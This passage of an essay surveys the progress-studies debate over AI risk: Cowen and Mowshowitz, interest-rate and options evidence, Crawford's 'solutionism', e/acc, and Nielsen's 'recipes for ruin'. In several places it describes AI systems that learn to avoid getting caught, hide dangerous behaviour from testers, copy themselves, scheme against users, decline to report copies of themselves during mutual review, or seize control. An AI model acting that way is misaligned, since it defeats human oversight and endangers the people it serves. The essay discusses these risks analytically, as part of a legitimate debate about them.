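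Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, answered Cowen almost paragraph by paragraph. He disagrees with Cowen about AI systems that become more capable than people, but accepts the case for progress nearly everywhere else. He thinks that most of the technologies people have slowed or suppressed were good, he wants more growth and less regulation, and he considered the direct risks of GPT-4 acceptable.

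Mowshowitz denies that the long run is as unpredictable as Cowen claims. He argues that a prediction can get the important part right without including any detail. An observer early in the Industrial Revolution could have predicted that industrial societies would dominate the others. Mowshowitz even finds a decent forecast of fire's effects in the myth of Prometheus. In the version he learned, the gods kept fire from humans because humans who had it would keep improving themselves and eventually displace the gods.

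One of Cowen's readers distinguished between predicting a technical failure and predicting a technology's long-term effects on society, a distinction I think Cowen's post badly needs. An engineer can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society over a century. Cowen's examples all concern long-term social effects, but whether an AI system will obey the people who run it is at least partly an engineering question.

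Mowshowitz also disputes Cowen's view that doom is a narrow outcome that requires many things to happen in order. He thinks a good outcome is the narrow one. He expects developers to build systems that are smarter and faster than people and easy to copy, and he expects somebody to give one of them an open-ended goal. He argues that control over the world helps with almost any such goal, so a system that can take control will do so, and few of the goals it might have leave much room for humans. He thinks the result would be the same even if many of the details changed.

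This argument does not depend on any one scenario, so being agnostic about scenarios does not answer it. However, part of Mowshowitz's support for it is weak, because it is another argument from counting: most possible arrangements of matter, and most possible minds, contain little that humans value. Developers train systems on human writing and then test them, rather than picking a mind at random from all the possible ones. The two sides disagree about whether that training and testing will be enough.

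Cowen gives no evidence for the drift towards pessimism beyond his own impression, and Mowshowitz says he almost never hears the reasoning Cowen describes from people worried about AI. If the drift exists, it is a good reason to be suspicious of very long arguments, including one's own, but it doesn't affect how dangerous AI is.

On China, Mowshowitz imagined that humanity would die with 50% probability if America built the most advanced AI first, and with 75% probability if China did. He did not endorse these numbers. He argued that if they were right, it might make sense for America to go first, but doing so would still be the most dangerous thing anyone had ever done, and nobody should talk as though an undefined 50% were close to zero. He also doubted that Chinese companies could do much more than imitate, a view that DeepSeek and others have since made harder to believe.

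Mowshowitz concedes that the world cannot stay as it is forever, and he did not expect anyone to prevent GPT-5. He responds to the plane analogy by saying that people who must fly eventually should work on air safety first, or build a different plane.

### When waiting pays

The critics refute the inference from "nobody can predict this" to "this is unlikely". But they do not show that holding back is safe, so Cowen's point that it also carries risks still stands. A world that declines to build advanced AI would still face its existing state risks, and patients would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. Comparing the two courses therefore requires estimating the danger of both.

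Suppose the chance of catastrophe from going ahead is somewhere between 0 and 40%, with every value equally likely. The average is 20%. For a single decision that cannot wait, only the average matters, because a gamble with a known risk of 20% ends in disaster exactly as often as one whose risk is equally likely to be 0 or 40%. Cowen's uncertainty therefore doesn't make the danger smaller. But if someone is equally ignorant about holding back and gives it the same range, its average risk is also 20%, and the uncertainty is no reason to prefer either course.

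The width of the range starts to matter when we can wait and learn more. For simplicity, suppose going ahead carries a risk of either 0 or 40%, with equal chances, and never going ahead carries a 25% risk from other causes. Waiting ten years adds a risk of about 2%, at 0.2% a year.

| Choice | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 20% |
| Hold back for good | 25% |
| Wait ten years, learn the true risk, then choose | 13.5% |
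| Wait ten years, learn nothing, then go ahead | about 22% |
| Wait ten years, learn the true risk, but be unable to restart | 25% |

The 13.5% is an average of two cases. If AI proves safe, society goes ahead and has faced only the 2% risk of waiting. If AI proves dangerous, society holds back and faces the 25% risk. With these numbers, researchers need to reach the right verdict only about two times in three for waiting to break even.

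The benefit of waiting depends on a wide range of possible risks. If the risk of going ahead is either 15% or 25%, the average is still 20%, but waiting to learn the true figure brings the total risk to about 21%, so waiting is no longer worthwhile. Someone as uncertain as Cowen says everyone should be therefore has more reason to wait than someone confident that the risk is about 20%, provided that we learn something by waiting and that the decision to wait can be reversed.

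Neither condition is easy to meet. Researchers may be able to learn some of what they need to know only by studying more capable systems than they have now. Pauses can also be hard to reverse. The American ban on supersonic flight over land was still in force after half a century, so progress writers have good reason to worry about pauses that never end. But building a system that escapes human control would be harder to reverse than any ban.

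The claim about China matters most here. If Chinese developers keep going while Americans wait, the United States will not have postponed the danger and may have less influence over it when it arrives. The argument does not show that the danger is small. Its strength depends on how far behind China is and whether an agreement is possible. Both are questions about the next few years, a period Cowen thinks people can forecast.

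Alexander also raised an objection relevant to abundance politics. Cowen had written that Americans designed or tolerated a decentralised society so that they could take plunges like this one. Alexander called that nonsense, arguing that modern America is very good at stifling innovation. He joked that, for once, the world had a problem that only obstructionists and overactive regulators could solve.

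### The demand for a model

Cowen then asked for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end. In remarks quoted in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, he said that he had asked many well-informed people for one, but as far as he could discover, none existed after some 20 years of serious discussion. By contrast, COVID and climate change both have many models, which people may dislike but can examine and test against data.

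Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model, which Cowen knew, does not meet the demand because it assumes a hazard rate and does not explain how an AI system gets out of control.

Some of the people who discussed his challenge proposed MTAIR, a project that breaks the danger into a chain of four steps: developers build advanced systems that can plan, the systems turn out to be misaligned, they do damage once deployed, and nobody can undo the damage. Each step is given a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If the four probabilities were 80%, 40%, 50% and 50%, the chance of the whole chain would be 8%. Two people can use a model like this to find which step they disagree about. But the probabilities are still judgements, with no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

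Others thought Cowen was wrong to ask for a mathematical model. A government that wants to know the chance of a war with China consults people who understand China and defence, without waiting for such a model. Even climate models cannot predict how governments would respond to waves of refugees. One critic imagined trying to forecast, long ago, that the descendants of apes would wipe out the ground sloths. The apes lived on a different continent, and a ground sloth could have crushed one in a fight. No trend pointed to the outcome, so a forecaster would have had to speculate about the invention of weapons.

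Cowen's demand for a model is also hard to reconcile with the post of March 2023. If nobody can forecast the effects of radical technology, nobody can build the model he wants, and its absence counts against his own optimism as much as against fear. A kinder reading is that he wanted frightened people to commit to something that could prove them wrong. Financial markets looked like a promising way to do this, because investors lose money when their expectations are mistaken.

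### Reading expectations from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had proposed a method in January 2023, and Cowen, who counts them among his favourite thinkers, devoted a Marginal Revolution post to their essay, titled *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023). The method uses real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in the future or to be dead, so in either case lenders would want a higher rate. Both aligned AI that makes everyone rich and unaligned AI that kills everyone should therefore raise real rates well before it arrives.

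In the simplest version of the standard theory, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + γ × g + δ

where ρ is people's impatience and g is the expected growth of consumption. The other two symbols mean what they did in the growth model: γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If γ is 2 and investors raise their growth forecast from 2% to 10% a year, the interest rate rises by 16 percentage points. If they instead come to believe in a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it rises by five.

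The essay offered two explanations for the low real rates on 30- to 50-year loans in January 2023. Investors might be right that transformative AI was unlikely in that period, or they might be badly wrong, in which case there was easily $1 trillion to be made in the US Treasury market alone. The essay relied on the idea that markets are usually hard to beat, and said they were decisively rejecting the arrival of such AI within ten years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) then turned the argument into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

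The theory has some gaps. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), points out that growth also brings better goods and entirely new ones. People may prefer to save for goods they can't buy today, so rates could fall as AI approaches. Greater uncertainty about the future can also lower rates, because people save more as a precaution. One commenter doubted that anyone responds to the prospect of doom by borrowing and spending. People may instead plan as though they will survive, since their plans matter only if they do.

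How large the effect should be is also disputed. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) puts one-year interest rates at 10 to 16% when households expect transformative AI. Actual rates have been far lower.

The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi then tried to measure the effect directly. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), they looked at how US bond yields, the interest rates that bonds pay their buyers, moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Under the theory, yields should have risen if each release brought transformative AI closer. Instead, they fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average.

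Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) sums up these results as "No". Andrews and Farboodi concluded nearly the opposite. If investors thought AI was unimportant, a new chatbot would not move the price of government debt. The price did move, and the puzzle was why it moved in the wrong direction.

In the current version of the study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) extend the analysis to 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and find that yields stay lower for about six weeks. The falls are concentrated around releases after which the forecasting site Metaculus moved its date for general AI closer, so they seem to follow good news about AI progress. In the simple model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme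 outcome by about 0.098 points.

That last figure is hard to take literally. If the effects of 30 releases added up, investors would have cut their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by almost three percentage points, so their initial estimate must have been at least that high. It seems more likely that the simple model leaves something out.

There are several possible explanations for lower bond yields. AI might enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds expect to fall behind, or it might enrich households that save much of their income. Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron also question the gloomy reading in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They suggest that an AI boom would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025)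 adds the complication that yields fall after companies release closed models but rise after the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Interest rates have risen since 2020, and in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether news about AI helps explain why. They studied the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, which many estimates put about one percentage point higher than in 2020. Over the three-day windows around AI releases, the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, so AI news doesn't appear to explain the rise. News about government borrowing explained perhaps a fifth of it, and the rest is unexplained.

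The bond market reacts to AI, but economists disagree about what the reaction means, so it is weak evidence that investors have considered the danger and dismissed it. Even a perfect reading of interest rates would leave open the most important question, whether investors expect paradise or extinction, because the theory predicts the same rates for both.

### Should worried people bet against the market?

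Cowen also challenged people who fear a catastrophe, arguing that they should hold investments that pay off in one. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), he recommends "out-of-the-money" puts. A put pays its owner if shares fall below a set price by a set date. It is out of the money while shares are above that price, and cheap if they would have to fall a long way to reach it. Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts and putting the rest in ordinary shares. Few worriers do this, and he suspects that those who don't do it don't believe, deep down, that things will be that bad.

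The post quotes the journalist Tom Chivers's objection to betting against shares. He expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make the bet a terrible idea. He also sees a real chance that AI kills everyone, in which case the bet would be pointless.

Asset-pricing theory supports Chivers on the second point. An asset's price is its expected payoff, with each possible future weighted by how much investors would value money in it. Nobody values money after extinction, so that future has a weight of zero. Suppose there is an 85% chance of a boom, a 5% chance of a crash that people survive, and a 10% chance of sudden extinction. A put pays off usefully only in the crash. If the chance of extinction rises to 20% and the chance of a boom falls to 75%, the put is worth no more than before.

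Andrews and Farboodi explain that comparing the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date does not help either, because extinction would wipe out both payoffs and so cancels out of the comparison. The danger can appear only as investors' general reluctance to hold anything that pays later, which affects interest rates along with everything else that moves them.

Matthew Yglesias (2026), a journalist close to abundance politics, responded to the challenge on 10 September in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. He reports that the investment advice he gets from people worried about safety is mostly bullish. He followed their advice to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, but not their advice to get a job at Anthropic and benefit from its stock. Some of them recommend out-of-the-money calls on the whole stock market, which pay off only if shares rise sharply. They think AI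 will transform the world and might then kill everyone, and that the first prediction matters more to an investor. The investors who disagree with them are those who think AI is a bubble.

Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing that the worried position is so hard to tell apart from optimism, and predicted that Cowen would not be satisfied. Cowen had already put "my friends and I made a lot of money buying Nvidia stock" on a list of bad answers. He objects that such bets are too easy, since shares tend to earn a normal return even for someone whose theory is completely wrong.

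That is fair for Nvidia shares but not for the calls, which expire worthless if the boom fails to come. Bullish bets can also go badly. Aschenbrenner, who wrote the growth model, later founded an AI-focused hedge fund, Situational Awareness. According to Cowen, it lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026, though he did not think this a particularly worrying sign for AI. Such bets test whether AI will be as powerful as the worriers say, not whether it will be dangerous, and Cowen is right that hardly anyone has put money on the danger.

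The success of the Nvidia advice also counts against him. If people who took AI seriously could make so much money from it, investors had been underestimating AI, so their calm about its risks deserves less trust.

Cowen (2026) kept up the argument in September by linking, in *Wednesday assorted links*, to the claim that interest rates would go "to the moon" if investors faced an all-or-nothing future. On this view, nobody would lend at 5% if they would either never be repaid or miss a stock market boom. The claim repeats the argument from interest rates and has the same gaps.

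A day earlier, Cowen (2026) had discussed the share prices of cybersecurity firms in *Callum Williams on cybersecurity prices*. Williams, an economics journalist, observed that the prices had been volatile for weeks but had moved much more between 2020 and 2023, when nobody connected them with existential risk. Cowen called this "hardly the final word" and said he was more pessimistic than the numbers suggested, but he still preferred such evidence to scare stories. Share prices are suitable evidence for a danger like hacking because the damage is gradual and investors survive to respond to it.

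Cowen's best reply to Chivers is that many AI disasters would also have a stage, perhaps long before the end, when markets crash while people are still around to collect on their insurance. But that insurance is expensive, which limits how much this reply helps. One fund that holds contracts on future market turbulence lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years, and the COVID crash only brought it back to its level of three and a half years earlier.

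Suppose buyers of puts ordinarily get back half of what they spend, and a crash pays 50 times the price. If someone expects a 5% chance of a visible AI crash over the next 20 years, and the market has overlooked it, that adds about 0.25 percentage points a year to the odds of a payout. The buyer gets back an extra 12.5 cents per dollar spent, so the puts still lose money on average. They would break even if the extra chance were about 1% a year, or a little less for someone who would especially need the money in a crash. Chivers can therefore turn down the trade without contradicting himself if he thinks the end would come suddenly or the warning is decades away. Someone who expects a 10% chance of a visible AI disaster within ten years should probably buy the puts.

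## Safety as a part of progress (2023 to 2025)

While Cowen asks people who fear AI to produce a model or place a bet, Jason Crawford mostly argues with his fellow enthusiasts for technology. In 2023 he began telling them that the dangers of AI are real and that reducing those dangers is part of their job. He developed the idea over the next two years in essays, a published dialogue and a book-length manifesto. The idea works well for most kinds of danger, but much less well for one that allows no second attempt.

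### Safety as something people make

Crawford argues in *Will AI kill us all?* (2023) that progress produces safety as well as wealth. People have always lived with fire, plague, famine and shipwreck. Technology made these much less deadly, though it also added boiler explosions and plane crashes. Clean water and safe air travel are examples of safety as a product of progress, and both took engineers, scientists and officials a long time to create.

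For most of history, people learned safety from accidents. The first cars had no seat belts or turn signals, and many X-ray technicians lost their hands from working with unshielded machines. Crawford calls this way of learning reliable, but says it required people to die. During the twentieth century, societies began to address more dangers in advance, for example by testing drugs before allowing their sale.

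Crawford approves of this change and thinks it results from greater safety. People who expect to live to 80 have more reason to worry about a new machine than people who could catch cholera any week, because they have more to lose. This resembles the wealth effect in Aschenbrenner's growth model. Crawford is unusual among progress writers in accepting that people in a safer world should demand more caution with new technology.

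He does think safety culture has gone too far in places, and blames it for stunting nuclear power and delaying medical treatments. Opponents of new technology have also long used safety arguments to fight it. In 1820s Britain, one commentator wanted Parliament to limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour, before any passenger locomotive service existed.

Crawford's other argument is political. He says that supporters of AI who deny its risks lose credibility, and that a worried public will adopt some plan or other. If nobody offers one that lets development continue, the public may choose one that stops it.

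One reader complained that the essay did not engage with people who expect AI to kill everyone. Crawford replied that he wrote it for "anti-doomers" who dismiss the whole subject. That is a reasonable choice, but the essay therefore shows only that AI has risks worth working on, which people can accept whether they put the chance of extinction at 0.1% or 50%.

### Four lenses

In March 2023, Crawford had already tried to describe the risks in *Four lenses on AI risks*, published by The Roots of Progress. Each lens compares AI to something more familiar.

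AI is software and will have bugs. Because developers train it without fully understanding it, their tests will miss some that appear only in use. Such bugs would be serious in software that runs power plants. AI can also be seen as a complex system that might behave like the financial system, which can look stable for years and then collapse with little warning.

Viewed as an agent, AI raises the principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to pursue your goals instead of their own. An employee, for example, may chase a bonus at the company's expense. Crawford adds a worse possibility, that training agents to follow a rule will teach some of them only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The chatbots of March 2023 did not act on their own, but he said developers would inevitably build systems that did, and they have since done so.

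The last lens is AI as a more advanced culture or a more intelligent species. At best, people would live like pets, comfortable but no longer in charge. At worst, AI would exploit or exterminate them, or drive them extinct through neglect. Crawford suspected that how much people worry depends largely on whether they find this far-fetched or obvious.

The lenses also differ in how much people can learn from failure. When a bug crashes a delivery robot, engineers find out what to fix. An agent that has learned not to get caught passes its tests, so a good result could mean that the agent is safe or good at hiding things. If an AI system took over the way a superior species might, people would have no chance to build a better version. Crawford admitted that he did not yet have solutions for any of the four.

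Crawford has been more reluctant to reason about the most extreme case. In a Progress Forum exchange recorded in *All of James Babcock's Comments + Replies*, Babcock asked him about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable before people can react. Crawford said he could not prove that this would not happen, but that such scenarios are extremely difficult to reason about. He thought safety was mostly a job for the technologists and founders who build and deploy the technology.

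### Neither effective altruism nor e/acc

The debate intensified in the autumn of 2023. In October the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his Techno-Optimist Manifesto. In November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Many people blamed effective altruists on the board for the dismissal. Crawford responded on 28 November with a blog post, *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*.

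He began with effective altruism, which he thought was creating catastrophes, first through the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then at OpenAI. He also found its preoccupation with extinction exhausting. He later added notes saying that the post was not a case against effective altruism or against worrying about existential risk. He also wrote that he might have misread events at OpenAI and misrepresented the investor Jaan Tallinn, whom he had quoted to support his criticism of the movement.

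His real target was e/acc, which, as far as he could tell, consisted of little more than "memes and vibes". He loved its boldness and ambition, but said that nobody could build a wonderful future without good answers about risk and governance. He counted not dying among the best features of such a future. He called his alternative *solutionism*, the view that problems are real but people can solve them. Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, gave the post a net score of zero.

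Crawford was a little unfair to e/acc, which does have a doctrine, though a strange one. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, who posts as "Beff Jezos". The tenets quoted in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* include making intelligence independent of any particular physical material and spreading beyond the solar system to find more energy. According to these tenets, an exclusive focus on improving humans is "awfully anthropocentric", and people will one day regard it as they now regard the belief that the sun goes round the Earth. If the only goal is more intelligence, machines that replaced humanity might count as a success.

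Andreessen's aims are closer to Crawford's. He wants abundance for people and thinks more technology can solve any material problem. He also expects enormous change from AI. *Beginning the intelligence age* (The Immanent Frame, 2026) quotes him as writing that "we are poised for an intelligence takeoff". But his manifesto lists existential risk among the ideas he opposes, and it describes slowing AI as a form of murder because people would die whom the technology could have saved. His June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, had called the fear that AI might decide to kill humanity a category error, arguing that AI is not alive and wants nothing.

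| Question | Crawford | Andreessen | e/acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is progress for? | Human well-being | Abundance, and the spread of life on Earth and beyond | More intelligence, which need not be human |
| Could AI end humanity? | Possibly, but he gives no probability | No, because AI has no goals of its own | Little concern, and replacement by machines might be acceptable |
| Who should decide? | Mainly developers and independent testers, with the law to stop rogue actors | Builders competing in free markets | Open competition, with no central control |
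| What may be restricted? | Developers should test models before release, but governments should not license them | Crimes committed with AI, under existing law | Almost nothing |

The biggest difference is in the first row. In *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, Crawford describes technology as good only because it promotes human flourishing, so he has a reason to reject a technology that doesn't. Andreessen has the same reason, but an e/acc writer who values intelligence for its own sake does not. Andreessen's confidence rests on the claim that machines won't pursue objectives of their own because they aren't alive and don't want anything. That inference looks weak even if machines are as he describes, because a chess program pursues an objective without being alive or wanting anything.

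The two other camps also have more faith in growth as a cure. An e/acc newsletter of December 2022, quoted by a guest essayist in the Daily Maverick, said that humanity should "grow out of" its problems. Crawford agrees that growth helps, but thinks somebody still has to identify each problem and work on it. *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* objects to Andreessen by comparing techno-optimism to early economic theories, many of which suited the economies of their day but failed in later ones. Techno-optimism may have aged in the same way, because technology has become so powerful.

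Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed another middle way, d/acc, in November 2023. The "d" stands chiefly for defence. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, and to avoid both losing control of AI and concentrating power in a few hands. He later debated Verdon on the a16z crypto show, in the episode *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*.

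Outsiders tend to miss these distinctions. The *AI Triad* event at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center divided the debate into accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics. Crawford presumably represented the accelerationists, since the other two guests came from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the AI Now Institute.

### The dialogue in Asterisk

Crawford defended his position against a friendlier opponent in Collier and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024). Clara Collier edits the magazine Asterisk and is an effective altruist, though she does not give priority to the far future.

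Crawford said the two movements start from different fears. Effective altruists tend to see progress as almost unstoppable, so they think they might at best delay it and gain a decade or two to prevent extinction. Progress writers see it as fragile, because most inventive periods in history were short. They also distrust long chains of calculation, and often invoke radical uncertainty when asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

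Collier also dislikes such probabilities, partly because one person may mean extinction and another a comfortable life in a nature reserve run by machines, but thinks it goes much too far to call the risk unknowable. The arguments for the risk mostly concern existing technology and how it may develop over a few years or decades. If nobody can predict anything about that, nobody can say whether AI will change everything or hardly anything, and few people in either movement believe this.

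They came closest to agreement on *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Crawford accepted that society can and should steer what people invent. But he complained that he heard the idea praised in general far more often than he saw anyone work out what to do in a particular field, and that without such detail it slides into calls for a pause. It is also easy to steer in the wrong direction. Collier had been rereading the essay that introduced the idea, in which Nick Bostrom suggested that humanity might need to build advanced AI *faster* to protect itself against self-replicating nanotechnology. Crawford took this as evidence that prediction is hard.

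He wanted AI developers to test models thoroughly before release, monitor them afterwards and plan ahead for more capable ones. He also wanted better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI causes them. He opposed any new agency that would have to approve AI systems before release, especially one that demanded proof of safety. He also opposed licences for chips or training runs, because he thought the surveillance needed to enforce them would be frightening.

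Collier replied that a competent regulator can be good for an industry, as in aviation. But Collier conceded that the fear of nuclear power in the 1970s grew out of reasonable fears about nuclear weapons, and that AI safety campaigners could easily cause a similar overreaction.

Some of the disagreement is about motive and makes little practical difference. Collier recalled telling friends that progress writers might fund research on far-ultraviolet lamps, which kill germs in the air. Effective altruists wanted the lamps as protection against an engineered pandemic, and Collier guessed that progress writers would want them because colds and flu keep people off work. Crawford gave exactly that reason in a tweet about two days later. The two groups can jointly fund technologies that protect people and hurt nobody, even if they still disagree about philosophy.

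### What the manifesto adds

Crawford serialised *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* online from 2024 and finished it in October 2025. That December, he said that MIT Press would publish a revised version, probably in early 2027 (The Roots of Progress, *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto, wrapup and publishing announcement*). It has not appeared as of early December 2026. A bookseller lists it for 4 May 2027 under a new title, *The Progress Manifesto*.

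The book's model solutionist is the chemist William Crookes, whose story Crawford tells in *Blind optimism is not a cure for blind pessimism*. In 1898 Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat from about 1931 unless farmers found far more nitrogen fertiliser than the mines of Chile could supply. He called on chemists to make it from air. By 1913 Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch had an industrial process for this, and billions of people now depend on it for food. Crawford contrasts Crookes with Paul Ehrlich, who declared in 1968 that mass famine was unavoidable and supported compulsory population control.

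Crawford acknowledges that Crookes got the details wrong. The harvest of 1931 set a record, helped by tractors and tougher wheat. But the conditions were also favourable. Crookes could measure the shortage, had decades to prepare and could already describe a chemical solution. A food shortage would also have raised prices long before it caused mass starvation.

In *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (July 2025), Crawford compares AI to energy. A labourer exerts about 100 watts, while the average American uses energy at about 10,000 watts, the equivalent of 100 servants. Crawford expects AI to multiply the mental work available to each person in the same way, and estimates that the United States will have computing power equal to 100 human brains per person by about 2037. People would manage AI workers. Once AI can also manage, humanity would act as "the board of directors for the economy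 and the world".

The main danger he discusses is that people might stop governing and simply accept whatever happens. He takes this from the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, which warns that AI could do so much work so quickly that humans could not oversee it. By his own figures, if each of those 100 assistants wrote one page of reports an hour, their owner would have 2,400 pages to read every day.

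Crawford proposes having AI systems check one another, with one writing a plan and others criticising it. He notes that the models must differ, because a system might not report a copy of itself. Suppose a reviewer misses one dangerous plan in ten. Three reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would all miss only one in a thousand, but three copies with the same blind spot would still miss one in ten. The scheme therefore depends on how different the models are, and companies that train similar systems on similar data may not provide enough variety.

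He also predicts in this chapter that AI developers will get past each obstacle, including shortages of data, energy and chips. He was right to expect rapid progress. But AI's dangers depend largely on its capabilities, so a writer who forecasts the capabilities this confidently cannot easily treat the dangers as unpredictable.

The claim that safety is part of progress has a similar difficulty. In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, Crawford first denies that there is a trade-off between safety and progress. He then says that people trade the speed of new drugs against their safety to get the most progress in health. The second statement is the accurate one. Defining progress to include safety is useful because it stops people from treating safety as an obstacle, but someone still has to decide how much speed to give up for it.

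### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who had written with Collison before the 2019 essay, developed such strong doubts about AI that he considered taking down his online book about neural networks. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asked whether progress itself might be the problem.

Nielsen first argues that as people understand the world better, they build stronger tools, which give ordinary individuals more power to do good or harm. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to obtain weapons that could kill almost everyone. He thinks a similar group would find this far easier today.

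Nielsen then asks whether science will ever discover a *recipe for ruin*, meaning simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one now, but nobody in 1900 would have believed that bringing two lumps of metal together in the right way could destroy a city. That possibility had always existed in nature, and people found it once they understood enough physics. Nielsen thinks they will probably find recipes for ruin too, if research continues under present institutions.

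Whether a discovery is ruinous depends partly on what else exists at the time. A virus that would devastate one population may not harm one that is already immune, so it helps to invent the defence first. But some recipes for ruin might defeat every defence, and Nielsen calls these dominant. His example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He thinks self-replicating machines that consume their surroundings are more plausible, and notes that living things have twice done something similar, at the origin of life and when microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen. The only protection against a dominant recipe would be to avoid developing the science that leads to it.

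Nielsen would probably leave all this to future generations if advanced AI were not on the horizon, since people have coped with technology surprisingly well. But he expects superhuman AI to speed up discovery, so that the recipes are found sooner. Alignment doesn't solve this, because a perfectly obedient system could do terrible damage in the service of a doomsday cult. For Nielsen, the central question is therefore how much power AI confers, whoever controls it.

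The risk depends heavily on how cheap the recipe is, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 8 million people have the skill and money to follow a recipe, each has a one in 100 million chance of trying it in a given year, and each attempt has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe over ten years is about 0.8%. If the recipe becomes cheap enough for 800 million people, the world faces an average of eight attempts a year and the ten-year chance rises to about 55%, even though each person is no more likely to try. A defence that stops nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed lowers it to about 8%.

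Nielsen knows he offers little direct evidence that such recipes exist, and he explains why good evidence may be hard to get. If people can already describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning may lead people to prevent the disaster, and responsible people hesitate to publish instructions. These points partly answer Cowen's demand for a model, but they make the claim hard to test, so a sceptic can reasonably give it less weight than a danger with a known mechanism.

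### Learning before the first disaster

Crawford comes closest to answering Nielsen in his chapters on solutionism, though he did not write them as a reply. In *Problem-solving is fundamental to human nature*, he points to people's long record of solving many kinds of problems. He thinks they can continue because there are so many possible solutions. For example, chemists have catalogued around 100 million compounds, while the number of possible small molecules may exceed 10^60.

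Neither point is a strong reply to Nielsen. Survivors wrote the record, so it could not include a failure that killed everyone. The vast space that contains undiscovered medicines presumably also contains undiscovered poisons. Greater intelligence speeds up the search for both, and defenders must protect everyone from an attacker who needs only one recipe.

Crawford's history of safety testing in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve* is a better argument. Early electricity caused so many fires that some people suspected a wave of arson. Insurers paid for Underwriters Laboratories, which by 1923 had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance. One cheap toaster caught fire after six minutes. The laboratory also built a furnace with a hydraulic ram to test columns under the heat and weight of a burning building. Before that, engineers could learn how a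 column behaved only from real fires.

The furnace shows how people can learn from failure by causing it on a small scale, without suffering a disaster. Crawford sees AI testing the same way, and calls outside testers the Underwriters Laboratories of AI. Before OpenAI released its o1 model, for example, testers checked whether it would help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, copy itself elsewhere or scheme against its users.

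But the comparison has limits. Testers of AI have to guess which dangers to look for, whereas the laboratory knew it was looking for fire. An AI system may have learned to hide dangerous behavior from testers, which a toaster can't do. The old method also relied on recalling products, which is impossible with a recipe that has already spread. When a toxic medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, officials were able to confiscate the remaining bottles.

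However, the first failure need not be the final one. In the discussion of *Wizards and prophets of AI*, a draft on the case for doom that Crawford decided not to publish as it stood, one participant contrasted a takeover with chess. A professional chess player who meets a new opponent has already played many games, but has no such practice at acting in the messy real world. By that reasoning, an AI system that tried to seize control would also be on its first attempt, and might fail in a way that people noticed. The same could be true of a cult with a bad copy of a recipe. This is a reason for hope, but it depends on attackers being clumsy at first and on everyone else responding before they improve.

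Crawford's own proposals are therefore strongest where they don't require anyone to see the danger first. In Asterisk he supported monitoring sewage for new viruses, developing vaccines faster, and SecureDNA, a system that checks orders for synthetic DNA. These would help against many possible pandemics, including some that nobody has thought of. They would not help against a dominant recipe, and he proposes nothing else that would.

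He wants scientists to prevent the rest, because they see problems earliest and can judge when a technology is ready. In his history, governments play a larger role than this suggests. In 1954 the engineer Eugene Houdry demonstrated a catalytic device for cleaning exhaust gases, but catalytic converters became standard on new American cars only in 1975, after clean-air laws had forced manufacturers to cut emissions.

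The best case for leaving prevention to scientists is the Asilomar conference of 1975. Biologists had realised that combining DNA from different organisms might create dangerous germs. They called a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments to give themselves time, then agreed on safety rules before anyone was hurt. This is Crawford's best example of people preventing a disaster they had never seen, and it began with a pause, in a field that was not yet an industry.

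## How much risk is faster growth worth? (2023 to 2026)

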